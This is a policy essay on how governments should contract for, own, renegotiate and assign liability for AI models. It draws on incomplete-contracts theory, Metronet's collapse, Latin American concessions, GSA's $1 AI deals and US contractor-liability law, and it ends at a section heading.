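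The theory assumes a single buyer and a facility with no use outside the contract. That fits a secure installation for one ministry but hardly fits a developer with millions of commercial customers. Those customers pay for better models whatever the government does, so a private developer has more reason to improve quality than the equations imply. They also make the government less important to the developer. The pensions department's model got worse because the developer retrained it for everybody, and one department's complaint would not have stopped that.

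In the theory, the government bears all the damage and represents everyone who suffers it. In practice, a bad summary harms the claimant, and a bad target harms people abroad who have no vote. If officials undervalue that harm, a public manager will cut costs more than the theory predicts, and may cut them too much where the damage is great. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, a manager whose superiors ignored the harm would cut costs too much once θ passed 0.75. In that case, public ownership solves only part of the problem, and the people harmed still need a way to get compensation.

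### When only the developer knows the cost

The 1997 theory also assumes that both sides know the costs and benefits when they renegotiate, so they always reach a sensible deal. Schmitz (2023), in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, argues that the theory therefore cannot explain the failed negotiations that are common in practice. Under the same assumption, ownership stops mattering once the parties can write contracts that reward results. He finds that if one side has private information, different forms of ownership cause different failures, and ownership matters even with such contracts.

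Schmitz (2025), in *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts*, shows how this works when a service needs to change. Suppose getting the old version back is worth $80,000 to the pensions department. Running it could cost the developer anything from nothing to $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only the developer knows the actual cost. If the two deal at arm's length, the department's best offer is $40,000. The developer accepts if its cost is lower, so the old version returns 40% of the time, although its value exceeds its cost 80% of the time. On average the two sides together gain $24,000 out of a possible $32,000.

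Now suppose the department's staff work closely with the developer and can spend money to find out the true cost of a change. The department would then pay exactly that cost whenever it was below $80,000, and every worthwhile change would happen. The total gain is larger than at arm's length if finding out costs less than $8,000. If it costs between $8,000 and $16,000, the total gain is smaller, but the staff will still find out because, once the contract is signed, doing so saves the department money. The department ultimately bears that loss, since a developer that expects no profit from later changes will want a higher price at the start.

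Schmitz gives Palantir's software for police and intelligence agencies as one example of a service where close involvement might help. The result is a reason for caution about joint boards and embedded staff, which can cost more than they save. But although a developer's accounts can show what an old version costs to run, they can't show whether a model will behave well next year. Schmitz (2024) comes closer to that problem in *When Should the Government Own the Physical Assets*, which reconsiders Besley and Ghatak's rule for a non-profit organisation that privately learns how good the outcome is. He finds that public ownership becomes more attractive when high quality is unlikely. If this carries over to developers, a government that expects most models to have hidden flaws has more reason to own them.

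### Whether the theory can rank forms of ownership

Dagdeviren and Robertson, in *A critical assessment of the incomplete contracts theory*, argue that the theory gives no guidance on who should own public services. Their evidence is a five-year contract under which a Dutch and South African venture ran Ghana's urban water system from 2006. The operator had to cut the share of water that earned no revenue by at least 5% a year, but the contract did not state the starting level. Penalties depended on the operator's data, and there was no penalty for failing to supply them. The operator was also supposed to propose its own penalty for missing the 5% target. Because its fee was guaranteed, it had reason to keep these points in dispute, and the authorities never applied a penalty. When the contract expired, the state took the service back.

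The causes of all this were foreseeable. Dagdeviren and Robertson blame haste, inexperience and the prospect of more than $100 million in World Bank grants. They add that the private operator held up the state, whereas in the theory the risk is that the state holds up its own managers. In their view, outsourcing replaces one incomplete contract with another.

Critics of the theory are right about the politics, but they overstate what it claims. Hart and colleagues said that the case for private provision was extremely strong for schools where parents choose, but they leaned towards keeping prisons public. They also warned that a private contractor could hold up the government over foreign policy or weapons. The Ghanaian contract looks like a very bad case of high θ, in which an operator could do a lot of damage without breaking any enforceable term. The theory can rank forms of ownership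 given values for θ and λ. The stronger objection is that nobody has measured either for a frontier model, so people who disagree about ownership can choose values that support their own position.

The Ghanaian mistakes are also easy to repeat with AI. A contract that requires a model to become safer needs a starting measurement, and one that relies on the developer's own test results needs a penalty for withholding them. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their classified agreement in a few days, which left very little time to settle either term.

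McGaughey (2025), in *Is public ownership or privatisation better?*, is more hostile to the case for private ownership. He argues that private contractors' employees have no more reason to innovate than civil servants do, and that a government could give its staff the same authority and rewards by contract. He thinks voters give governments a stronger reason to improve quality than a contractor without competitors has, and he regards private monopoly profit as money the public could have invested. His point about employees is a good one, since most AI researchers work for a salary and shares and do not own the company. His point about rewards is weaker, because a government can promise a bonus for a safer model, but if no court can verify that the model is safer, the researcher has to trust the government to pay.

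McGaughey's test is whether newcomers can get the property they need to compete. Where skills, networks or natural monopoly keep them out, he favours public ownership, citing evidence from water, electricity, rail and telecoms in wealthy countries. By this test most AI should be private for now, because several companies train frontier models and others can build on models that anyone may download. That would change if the cost of training left only one or two developers. But his evidence comes from industries where the service changes slowly and innovation matters less. Shleifer's *State versus Private Ownership* takes the opposing view that private ownership is generally better wherever incentives to innovate and contain costs must be strong, and that contracts and regulation can address many social goals. His point about incentives is convincing for frontier models. Whether contracts can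 also secure safety depends on how much of it they can specify, and the evidence on tests and monitoring is discouraging.

### Control without owning the company

A government has options besides owning a developer or renting its service. Hart and colleagues note that who owns a prison may matter less than who has the right to run it for a certain time. A government could buy that right for one model by licensing a fixed copy for five years and running it on its own servers. It would then hold the residual control rights over the version, hosting and monitoring, and the developer would still have reasons to train better models for everyone else. Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon was already close to this.

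For the pensions department, a hosted service with a monthly count of missing details would probably be enough, and it would improve as the developer's models did. A licensed copy makes more sense for targeting or intelligence analysis, where mistakes are harder to count and the government may need to act on a suspicion before anyone can prove a breach. But officials also most need an outside check in those uses, and the developer cannot see or stop what they do with a copy on the government's own servers.

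The copy would become outdated as rivals' models improved, and running it would not give the government the skill to repair it. If it had a hidden flaw, the department would probably still need the developer to find the cause and retrain the model.

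## Whether risk passed to a private partner stays there

A government that depends on a supplier will find it hard to make that supplier bear a loss. Suppose the pensions department had obtained its refund clause, requiring the developer to pay for reopening badly decided claims. After a bad update the refunds mount up, and the developer tells the department to waive them or lose the service at the end of the month. Letters keep arriving and the staff know only one system, so the department waives the refunds and bears a cost that the contract had assigned to the developer. This has happened many times in public-private partnerships (PPPs) for railways, roads and water, and Britain's auditors documented one of the most expensive cases.

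### Metronet's contracts and collapse

Around 2000 the British government wanted to make up for decades of underinvestment in the London Underground. It doubted that London Underground, the public company that ran the network, could deliver big projects on time and within budget. It therefore had private firms maintain and modernise the lines under 30-year public-private partnership (PPP) contracts, while London Underground continued to run the trains. Metronet, a pair of companies with the same owners, took on two-thirds of the modernisation. The work would cost at least £8.7 billion in the first seven and a half years, according to the National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009).

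Nobody knew what condition some assets were in, so Metronet could claim payment for necessary extra work that it had not foreseen. If asked, an independent official, the PPP Arbiter, would decide how much of the extra cost the public should pay. The Arbiter would allow only economical and efficient spending, so Metronet needed good records to get its money back.

Metronet's five shareholders, Balfour Beatty, Bombardier, WS Atkins, EDF and Thames Water, were also its suppliers. A company with a fifth of the shares that billed Metronet an extra £10 million would receive all of it as a supplier and bear about £2 million of it as an owner. Many decisions needed all five to agree. Metronet's managers changed often and knew less about costs than the suppliers did. They lacked good figures even for what a station or a length of track cost.

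The banks and the Department for Transport might also have noticed the problems at Metronet. The banks had lent it large sums, but London Underground had guaranteed 95% of the debt, so the banks stood to lose only 5%. They released loans without asking for evidence that Metronet was delivering the work. The department paid about £1 billion a year towards the modernisation but was not a party to the contracts. Parliament had handed responsibility for the Underground to London's mayor, and the department had to pay its grant to Transport for London, the mayor's transport body, without conditions.

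By February 2006 Metronet was forecasting £1.2 billion of extra spending. The department decided to stay out of the dispute and relied on London Underground to press the company to go to the Arbiter. Metronet took a year to agree and spent another £1.1 billion in that time. In July 2007 it went into administration, a British insolvency procedure in which an outsider runs a company that can't pay its debts. In February 2008 London Underground had to buy the guaranteed debt for £1.747 billion, using a £1.7 billion grant from the department. Three months later Transport for London took over Metronet's assets and liabilities.

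### Which failure caused which loss

Most of the £1.7 billion, the largest sum in the affair, was not a loss. It repaid at once borrowing that the public would otherwise have paid off over 30 years, and the public kept the track and stations that the borrowing had financed. The National Audit Office compared what the public sector spent with the value of the work it received, and put the direct loss to taxpayers at between £170 million and £410 million.

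| What went wrong | What it led to | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who were also suppliers, and poor cost records | Inefficient work, with a direct loss of £170–410 million | Taxpayers |
| A year's delay in going to the Arbiter | Metronet wasted about a tenth of the £1.1 billion it spent that year | Mostly taxpayers |
| No evidence to support claims for extra payment | Metronet ran out of money | Shareholders, who lost their investment |
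| A guarantee covering 95% of the debt | £1.7 billion due immediately | The Department for Transport |
| Poor control of station costs | Late work and cancelled station upgrades | Passengers |

The way Metronet bought from its own shareholders created the waste, and the guarantee determined who paid for it. Without a guarantee, the banks would have lost whatever part of their loans the finished work did not justify, so they would have had a reason to ask questions much earlier. The guarantee presumably made Metronet's borrowing cheaper while the company survived, but it also gave the banks, which were well placed to monitor the company, less reason to do so. Hart's argument for hiring one firm to build and operate an asset assumes that the firm bears its own running costs, but Metronet's owners could bill much of theirs to a company backed by public money.

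The department itself never formally guaranteed Metronet's debt, but it had told the lenders that it would not stand by and do nothing if London Underground could not meet its obligations. This was close to an implicit guarantee, the expectation that a government will cover a partner's losses without having promised to. The department eventually paid nearly the whole bill.

The shareholders lost their equity, so they bore some of the risk the contracts had assigned them. Tube Lines, which was responsible for the other third of the work, lasted longer but also ended up in public ownership. In 2010 the Arbiter set its price for the next seven and a half years well below what it had asked for, and Transport for London bought the company for about £310 million. An arbiter who sets a low price protects taxpayers only if the government can cope when the firm leaves.

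### How often governments and firms renegotiate

Few partnerships collapse as Metronet did. When one is in trouble, the two sides usually renegotiate the contract. Under a concession, a private firm runs a public service and usually collects the charges. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), José Luis Guasch examined about 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean. He found that the parties had renegotiated 54.4% of the transport concessions and 74.4% of the water concessions, on average just over two years after the award. Bitran, Nieto-Parra and Robledo (2013) counted more than 500 renegotiations on 59 highways in Chile, Colombia and Peru, an average of more than eight per road.

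Chile is the most telling case because it had a reputation for running concessions well. In *Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2009) found that the government had renegotiated 47 of the 50 Chilean concessions they examined. About a quarter of the total investment came from these renegotiations rather than the original competition.

Some renegotiation is healthy, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen during a 25-year contract. A government that refused every change could end up with a road in the wrong place. But unforeseen events should accumulate slowly, so when a contract is renegotiated in its second or third year, it seems more likely that at least one side expected this from the start.

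A bidder that expects to renegotiate can bid below its costs. Suppose Firm A can build a road for $100 million and expects to win $10 million in later talks with the ministry, so it bids $90 million. Firm B needs $110 million, but it has better lawyers and friends in the ministry and expects to win $30 million, so it bids $80 million. Firm B gets the contract, and the government eventually pays $110 million for a road that Firm A would have built for $100 million. Competition between bidders does not solve the problem, because it forces honest firms to bid low too and favours skill at renegotiating over skill at building roads.

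The ministry has its own reasons to reopen the contract. If it builds a new interchange with public money, the cost counts against this year's budget, and the finance ministry or the legislature may refuse it. If it asks the concession holder to build the interchange instead, it can pay by extending the concession or promising money in later years. Under the accounting rules that Engel and colleagues describe, such spending could escape the normal limits. The minister can then open the interchange before the election and leave a later government to pay for it. Officials with tight budgets are therefore often reluctant to resist renegotiation.

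### What worked in Chile

Chile changed its system in three ways. One was a contract with a flexible term, first tried in 1998 on the highway from Santiago to Valparaíso and Viña del Mar. Firms bid the total toll revenue they wanted, in present value, and the lowest bid won. The concession would last until the winner had collected that sum. Ignoring interest, a firm that bid $100 million and collected $10 million a year in tolls would keep the road for ten years, or for 20 if traffic was half as heavy. Under a fixed ten-year term, the same shortfall would have left the firm with $50 million and a strong case for a rescue.

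The flexible term also makes it easier to end the contract. If the government wants the road back after six years of normal traffic, it owes the remaining $40 million, less the maintenance costs the firm no longer has to pay. The two sides don't have to argue about future traffic. But a firm certain of its revenue has little reason to attract drivers, so the method suits services where the operator has little influence over demand.

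A 2010 law made the other two changes. An independent panel of experts now reviews disputes between the ministry and the concession holder, so the two can no longer settle the price of a change entirely between themselves. The concession holder must also put substantial added works out to tender, which removes most of the profit it could make by facing no competitors. Renegotiation then fell by more than 90%. The reforms overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, and newer contracts have had less time to need renegotiating. But the fall is very large, and each reform weakens a motive that Engel and colleagues identified.

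### The case for PPPs

Defenders of PPPs can point to better results during construction. In 2003 Britain's auditors found that 22% of projects under the Private Finance Initiative, the country's main PPP programme, had cost the public sector more than the contract price, compared with 73% of conventional public projects in an earlier survey. The auditors also found that 24% of the PPP projects were late, compared with 70% of the conventional ones. A contractor that isn't paid until the building opens has a strong incentive to finish it.

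Governments pay for price certainty. Blanc-Brude, Goldsmith and Välilä found that European roads built through public-private partnerships cost about 24% more at signing than conventional ones, roughly what a conventional road tends to add later in overruns. On those figures, the public pays about the same for construction but learns the price sooner. Knowing the price early can still be worthwhile, and a private operator that must maintain a road for decades may build it better. The benefit disappears if the government later takes back the risk it paid to transfer.

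### The one-dollar offers of 2025

AI developers have made offers to the federal government that closely resemble low bids. In August 2025 GSA announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. A few days later GSA made a similar $1 deal with Anthropic, covering all three branches of government, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These deals were made under OneGov, GSA's programme for centralised software purchases, and the prices could not have covered the developers' costs.

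American procurement rules call one form of this "buying-in", in which a company bids below its expected costs and plans to recover the difference through later changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief whose company Ask Sage helps organisations use AI, quickly filed formal protests against the General Services Administration's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that the deals broke the rules on pricing and competition and would lead to lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

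Chaillan had a commercial interest, but Tillipman, who had none, made a similar point in March 2026. She thought the real costs would come later, as staff built their work around one product, and that agencies should secure terms while they still had leverage. Few renewal terms were public in August. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports a reseller's warning that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price, but gives no figure.

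| Developer | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | From October 2026 to the end of 2028, half price on usage, with no minimum spend |
| Anthropic | $1, extended by a month to the end of October 2026 | 40% off usage, with no minimum spend |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | The same price, extended twice, until 28 February 2027 |

The price of ChatGPT therefore rose steeply for agencies that use it a lot. An agency with 10,000 staff who each use $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at list prices would have paid $1 for the first year and would now pay $600,000 a year. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, which would have cost the same agency another $1.8 million a year (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The government's own AI platform, USAi, began charging agencies in September too (Will, 2026, *USAi is no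 longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

The new pricing also returned a risk to the government. Under the flat fee, the developer covered the extra cost if staff used the model more than expected. Agencies now pay by the token, the small unit of text in which developers measure usage, so they cover that cost themselves. Wilkinson cites warnings from two analyst firms. Gartner says that vendors don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict, and Forrester says that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. The published terms of OpenAI's deal also fix a percentage discount, not a price, so agencies would still pay half of any rise in list prices.

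Even so, the renewals were milder than Tillipman's warning might suggest. Half price with no minimum is a reasonable offer, and an agency that dislikes it can use the model less. Google kept its price at 47 cents, presumably because it wanted users more than revenue. But the agencies had little certainty. Google's deal expired on Sunday 15 November, and the extension appeared on GSA's website two days later (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). An agency that relied on Gemini might not have known on that Monday what it would pay.

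GSA says that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from the AI agreements, but it did not explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA compared the offers with list prices, it overstated the saving, since few agencies would have paid full price to give everybody a chatbot. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, gave a better defence when she said that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. A cheap trial is a sensible way to buy something whose quality nobody can specify, but GSA would have done better to agree on a maximum price for the second year before the first began.

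### Whether AI developers have an implicit guarantee

The larger risk is that a developer fails altogether. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the White House that Stargate, its data centre project, had over $400 billion of planned investment over three years and was on its way to $500 billion. The company lost $13.5 billion in the first half of that year, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Like Metronet's banks, lenders who expected the federal government to step in would have less reason to ask whether such plans made sense.

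The argument grew after 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government would provide a "backstop" for financing the company's data centres. On a podcast the same day, Altman said he thought the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort", Gizmodo reported. Friar soon took back the word "backstop". Altman said he had meant catastrophes, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and not a company's debts. He wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout, since other companies would take a failed developer's place.

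Warren did not accept these assurances. She pointed out in her letter that OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately becoming so entangled with the government and the economy that Washington would have to help it. Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. A company can want cheap public finance for its suppliers without wanting a rescue, but that finance still reduces the company's own risk.

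The federal government has lent large sums to the companies that will power the data centres. In June 2026 it announced $17.5 billion of loans for ten large reactors to meet the data centres' demand for electricity (ABC News, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, 2026). A loan of up to $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects in Texas followed in July. Patteson's *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (2026) also links this loan to data centres, while the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Loans* describes it as a way to lower electricity costs and modernise the grid. A further package for two power companies followed in October (Walton, *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW*, 2026).

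None of these loans went to a frontier developer. They are public bets on the demand for electricity, and much of the expected growth in that demand comes from AI. If that growth fell short, the government would be owed money by utilities with too much capacity, though the country would still have a better grid and power stations that last for decades.

Whether AI developers have an implicit guarantee depends on whether one fails or the whole industry does. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and that no technology company is "too big to fail" as banks were. Sacks makes a similar argument. Both are persuasive if one developer fails while its rivals are healthy, because customers can switch. The Pentagon, for example, moved its Maven work off Claude within months. The arguments are much less persuasive if investors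 lose faith in the whole industry, because the rivals would be in trouble too.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, worries about an industry-wide collapse. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) writes that banks, insurers and pension funds are financing the industry's expansion, often through structures that hide who holds the risk, and that investors may be assuming a rescue like the one in 2008. He wants Congress to rule out a bailout now. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, likewise urges policymakers to prepare to refuse one.

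A government's promise to refuse a rescue has only limited credibility. In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG the next day. A Congress facing heavy losses in ordinary people's pensions could easily disregard a statement from 2026, and investors know it. The best evidence of an implicit guarantee would be lenders charging developers less interest than the risk warrants, but nobody in this debate offers any. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that developers' lenders have better reason to hope for a rescue than their shareholders do.

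Metronet suggests a more credible way to refuse a bailout. During its ten months in administration, the administrator and London Underground kept the maintenance going and slowed the station programme to control its costs. The banks got their money back because they had a guarantee, and the trains would have kept running even if the banks had not been repaid. A government could likewise arrange for its AI services to survive a developer's failure, for example through the deposit of model infrastructure that Kalash proposes, and let the investors take the loss. Owning shares in the developer would make this harder, since officials would then have their own investment to rescue.

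### How far the comparison holds

When Metronet failed, the public got tunnels, track and stations that would last for decades. A failed AI developer would leave a model that rivals might overtake within months and chips that lose value quickly. The public would therefore get much less from a rescue, which is a good reason not to attempt one.

Railway contractors usually renegotiate to ask for more money, but the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast, so a ministry that signed a ten-year fixed price for today's model would soon want to renegotiate. Short contracts avoid this and let the ministry settle most changes at renewal, when it can also switch suppliers. Its bill can still rise while prices fall, because agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a person asking questions.

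Competition is the most important difference. Only one firm can maintain a given stretch of the Central line, whereas an agency can try three chatbots in an afternoon. Competition probably did more than any contract term to keep the 2026 renewals reasonable. Moving an agency's actual work to another developer may be harder, however, and some agencies still buy from only one. The health department, for example, has made a sole-source award to Anthropic.

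The pensions department can rely mostly on competition because its task is fairly ordinary and it has several possible suppliers. Chile's remedies are more useful for specialised and classified work. Later versions of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements add redacted deliverables, which resemble the extra works that Chilean ministries used to give to the firm already on site. The Pentagon could instead invite all the developers on its classified networks to compete for each substantial addition. An independent panel with security clearances could decide whether a retrained model was worse and who should pay for retesting. The National Audit Office also recommended that public bodies be able to withhold payment until a contractor produces reliable records, which would work well for bills for token use.

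Even the flexible term might be useful. If a developer spends $50 million on a secure installation that only one ministry can use, the contract could run until the ministry's usage fees have repaid that sum with an agreed return. The ministry then could not exploit the developer's dependence on it, and both sides would know the price of ending early. But the ministry would need to cap the term, because an installation that took eight years to pay for itself would be obsolete long before then.

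## Who pays when a partnership harms outsiders

A refund clause or a flexible term divides losses between a government and its supplier but doesn't compensate anyone else. Suppose the pensions department's model leaves a heart condition out of a summary, a caseworker refuses the claim, and the claimant falls into debt before an appeal succeeds. The claimant isn't a party to the contract and may not know that the department used a model. Whether they recover the loss depends on the general law of liability, any immunity that protects the department or the developer, and whether the party at fault has the money to pay.

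### Liability as a reason to take care

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to avoid the next one. Here the developer could have found the fault by running the new version on a few hundred old letters before release. The claimant could not have prevented the mistake, so leaving the loss with the claimant prevents no future ones.

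The rule is less definite when both parties could have prevented the harm. Caseworkers, for example, could read the original letter before refusing anyone. If the developer paid for every error, the department would have less reason to make them do so, and if the department paid, the developer would have less reason to test. Courts often give each side a duty and make whichever side neglected its duty pay. That works for a caseworker who never opened the letter, but less well for a developer, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough for a kind of model that didn't exist a year ago.

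Claimants shouldn't have to wait while the department and the developer argue over who pays. It is simpler if claimants can recover everything from the department, which can then seek repayment from the developer. But developers' standard business terms usually cap what they owe a customer at about a year's fees, so a department that accepted those terms would bear most of a large loss itself.

Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer has $2 billion that a court could take. Each year there is a 2% chance that its model will cause $20 billion of damage to strangers, and $150 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 1%. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $200 million of expected damage. But the developer can't lose more than $2 billion, so testing saves it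 only 1% of that, or $20 million. It will skip the tests even though it is legally liable for all the damage.

| Who pays for the damage | What testing saves the developer each year | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with $20 billion to lose | $200 million | Yes |
| The developer, with $2 billion to lose | $20 million | No |
| The developer, up to a legal cap of $500 million | $5 million | No |
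| The government, under an unconditional indemnity | Nothing | No |
| An insurer covering the full $20 billion, which sets its price by the risk | $200 million in lower premiums | Yes |

With these invented numbers, liability alone makes the developer test only if it has at least $15 billion to lose. The leading developers are worth far more than that on paper, but investors would mark down a company whose model had just caused a catastrophe, and the victims could collect only what was left. Compulsory insurance looks like the best remedy in the table, but it depends on insurers being able to tell whether the tests reduce the risk. The evidence on how models behave under testing suggests that they would find this hard.

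### The government contractor defence

American law protects some government suppliers from liability even when they can pay. The rule comes from a lawsuit over the death of David Boyle, a Marine pilot whose helicopter crashed off Virginia in 1983. He survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. *Covering the Contractors* (2017) recounts how his father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch and won a jury verdict, which an appeals court reversed. Since 1950 the courts have barred suits against the government over injuries that arise from military service, so the father had nobody else to sue.

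In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the government contractor defence by five votes to four. The defence means that a supplier is not liable under state law for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

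The court reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against performance, and that the law already shields officials from suits over such decisions. If juries could hold the manufacturer liable for following the officials' choice, manufacturers would refuse the work or raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for the decisions the law protects. The court added the warning condition because, without it, a protected supplier would gain by keeping quiet about dangers.

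### Whether a learned model can meet a precise specification

Two examples in the *Boyle* majority opinion closely resemble government purchases of AI. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because nobody in government chose to leave it out. The manufacturer can also be liable if an official orders standard helicopters by model number and they happen to have hatches that open outward. An agency that buys access to a commercial model does much the same thing as that official. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" at accuracy specify even less about the design than a cooling capacity does.

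Lower courts have enforced the condition. Washington Group International did excavation and other work for the Army Corps of Engineers in New Orleans, and residents blamed it for flooding after Hurricane Katrina. A trial judge threw out their claims. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the federal appeals court, revived them because the specifications for the work at issue were not reasonably precise. Even without the defence, the company later won at trial because the court found that its work had not caused the floodwalls to fail.

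A developer could meet the condition more easily for the ordinary software around a model, where officials can approve exact rules about access and logging. For the model itself, it might rely on a 1993 decision by Judge Jon Newman's court. The court held that the defence covers replacement parts that the government bought knowing of a design defect, even though it had not known of the defect when it approved the design. It reasoned that reordering with that knowledge is as much a government decision as approving a drawing.

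If the Pentagon's tests before approval showed that a model invents a source in 3% of intelligence summaries, and the department ordered it anyway, the developer would have a good claim to the defence when an invented source hurt somebody. Its claim would be much weaker for a flaw that neither side had found, which is the kind that worries people most. The warning condition applies only to dangers the supplier knows about, so it doesn't cover such flaws, and a developer that tests less has less to disclose. Courts also disagree about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment, so a developer supplying an American pensions agency could not count on it.

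### When officials override a warning

An "any lawful use" clause makes the warning condition more important. Suppose a developer tells the department in writing that its model confuses ambulances with military trucks at night and that nobody should use it to choose targets after dark. The department decides the use is lawful and goes ahead, and the model marks an ambulance for a strike. The warning helps the developer's defence because the officials knew of the danger and accepted it.

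The warning does nothing for the people in the ambulance. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, excludes claims over policy judgements, wartime combat and anything that happens abroad. So the warning protects the developer, the exclusions protect the department, and the families may get nothing from either. Tillipman's point that a contractor's remedies arrive too late applies even more strongly to the families, since a contract dispute would pay the contractor and not the victims. A Pentagon official said in February that the military was itself responsible for using Anthropic's tools legally, but that responsibility is to Congress and the courts and includes no duty to compensate anyone.

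If officials insist on the final say over how a model is used, the government could reasonably pay for the harm that results. Congress could let victims claim compensation from the government whenever an agency used a model against a developer's written warning. Developers would then be tempted to issue too many warnings, as drug companies do on their labels, so a warning ought to count only if it describes a particular failure and gives evidence for it. Congress is unlikely to grant this right to foreigners in wartime, but the change would be more realistic for benefits, policing and border control.

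### Indemnities, pools and caps

An American agency can't normally promise to cover a supplier's losses without limit, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, produced it to the government's specifications under compulsory orders. They settled veterans' claims for $180 million in 1984, and two of the companies then asked the government to reimburse their shares. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1996 because the contracts did not promise indemnity and the justices would not infer such a promise. A developer forced to supply a model under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened in February, would therefore be safer if it obtained a written indemnity first.

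Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, lets defence agencies agree to contract terms that other laws would forbid, if those terms would help national defence. Under the rules that implement it, the head of a department can indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. The government then pays third parties' claims beyond the contractor's insurance, unless the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct. In 1998 the Army gave the maker of its anthrax vaccine this protection. The contract has to define the risk, which is manageable for a vaccine. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because a narrow definition would miss most of what might go wrong and a broad one would cover almost anything the developer did.

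The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear power operators to share the cost of accidents. Each station must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped there, though Congress undertook to consider further compensation for victims. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their usual defences, so victims need not prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the operators' pool was not used. The act also requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its nuclear contractors, including those that run its weapons laboratories. Contractors running a government AI laboratory on the same model would presumably demand similar cover.

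The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects companies that sell anti-terrorism products. Once the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the seller's liability for an act of terrorism is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. A higher grade of approval adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies, even to sales to private customers. Victims can defeat that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. Courts have hardly tested the act. MGM Resorts invoked it after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting because its security contractor had approval, but then settled with victims for up to $800 million.

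### Whether AI developers should have this protection

The best argument for extending these schemes is that the government chooses how the model is used. A company that hands over a model, can't see the prompts and has no right to refuse a lawful request has little control over its use, so making the company pay would prevent little harm. Insurance is also becoming harder to rely on. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Without cover, a careful developer with a valuable commercial business might avoid defence work, leaving the department with suppliers that have less to lose.

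However, any protection that ignores how carefully the developer behaved removes a reason to be careful, as the table shows. Under Price-Anderson, the problem is smaller because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors at the sites. The United States has no licence for frontier models, so a liability cap alone would give AI developers the protection that nuclear operators get without the same supervision.

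A pool of AI developers would also have fewer members to share the cost. Some 95 reactors can split $16 billion at $166 million each, but five frontier developers would each owe more than $3 billion, probably just as the accident was driving away all their customers. A pool would, however, give rivals a reason to watch each other. Nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and developers that shared the cost of one another's accidents might do something similar.

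The size of the subsidy is hard to know in advance. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the nuclear cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor, and Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later reworked the calculation and got $2.3 million. For AI, there is no accident record from which to estimate it even roughly. Temporary protection also tends to be extended. Congress first passed Price-Anderson for ten years and has now extended it to 2065.

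An indemnity seems easiest to justify for a specific use that the government has insisted on after a specific warning. In that case the government could most easily avoid the harm, so it should bear the loss. A general cap on developers' liability would also cover harm from training and testing, which officials don't control.

### Certification in exchange for protection

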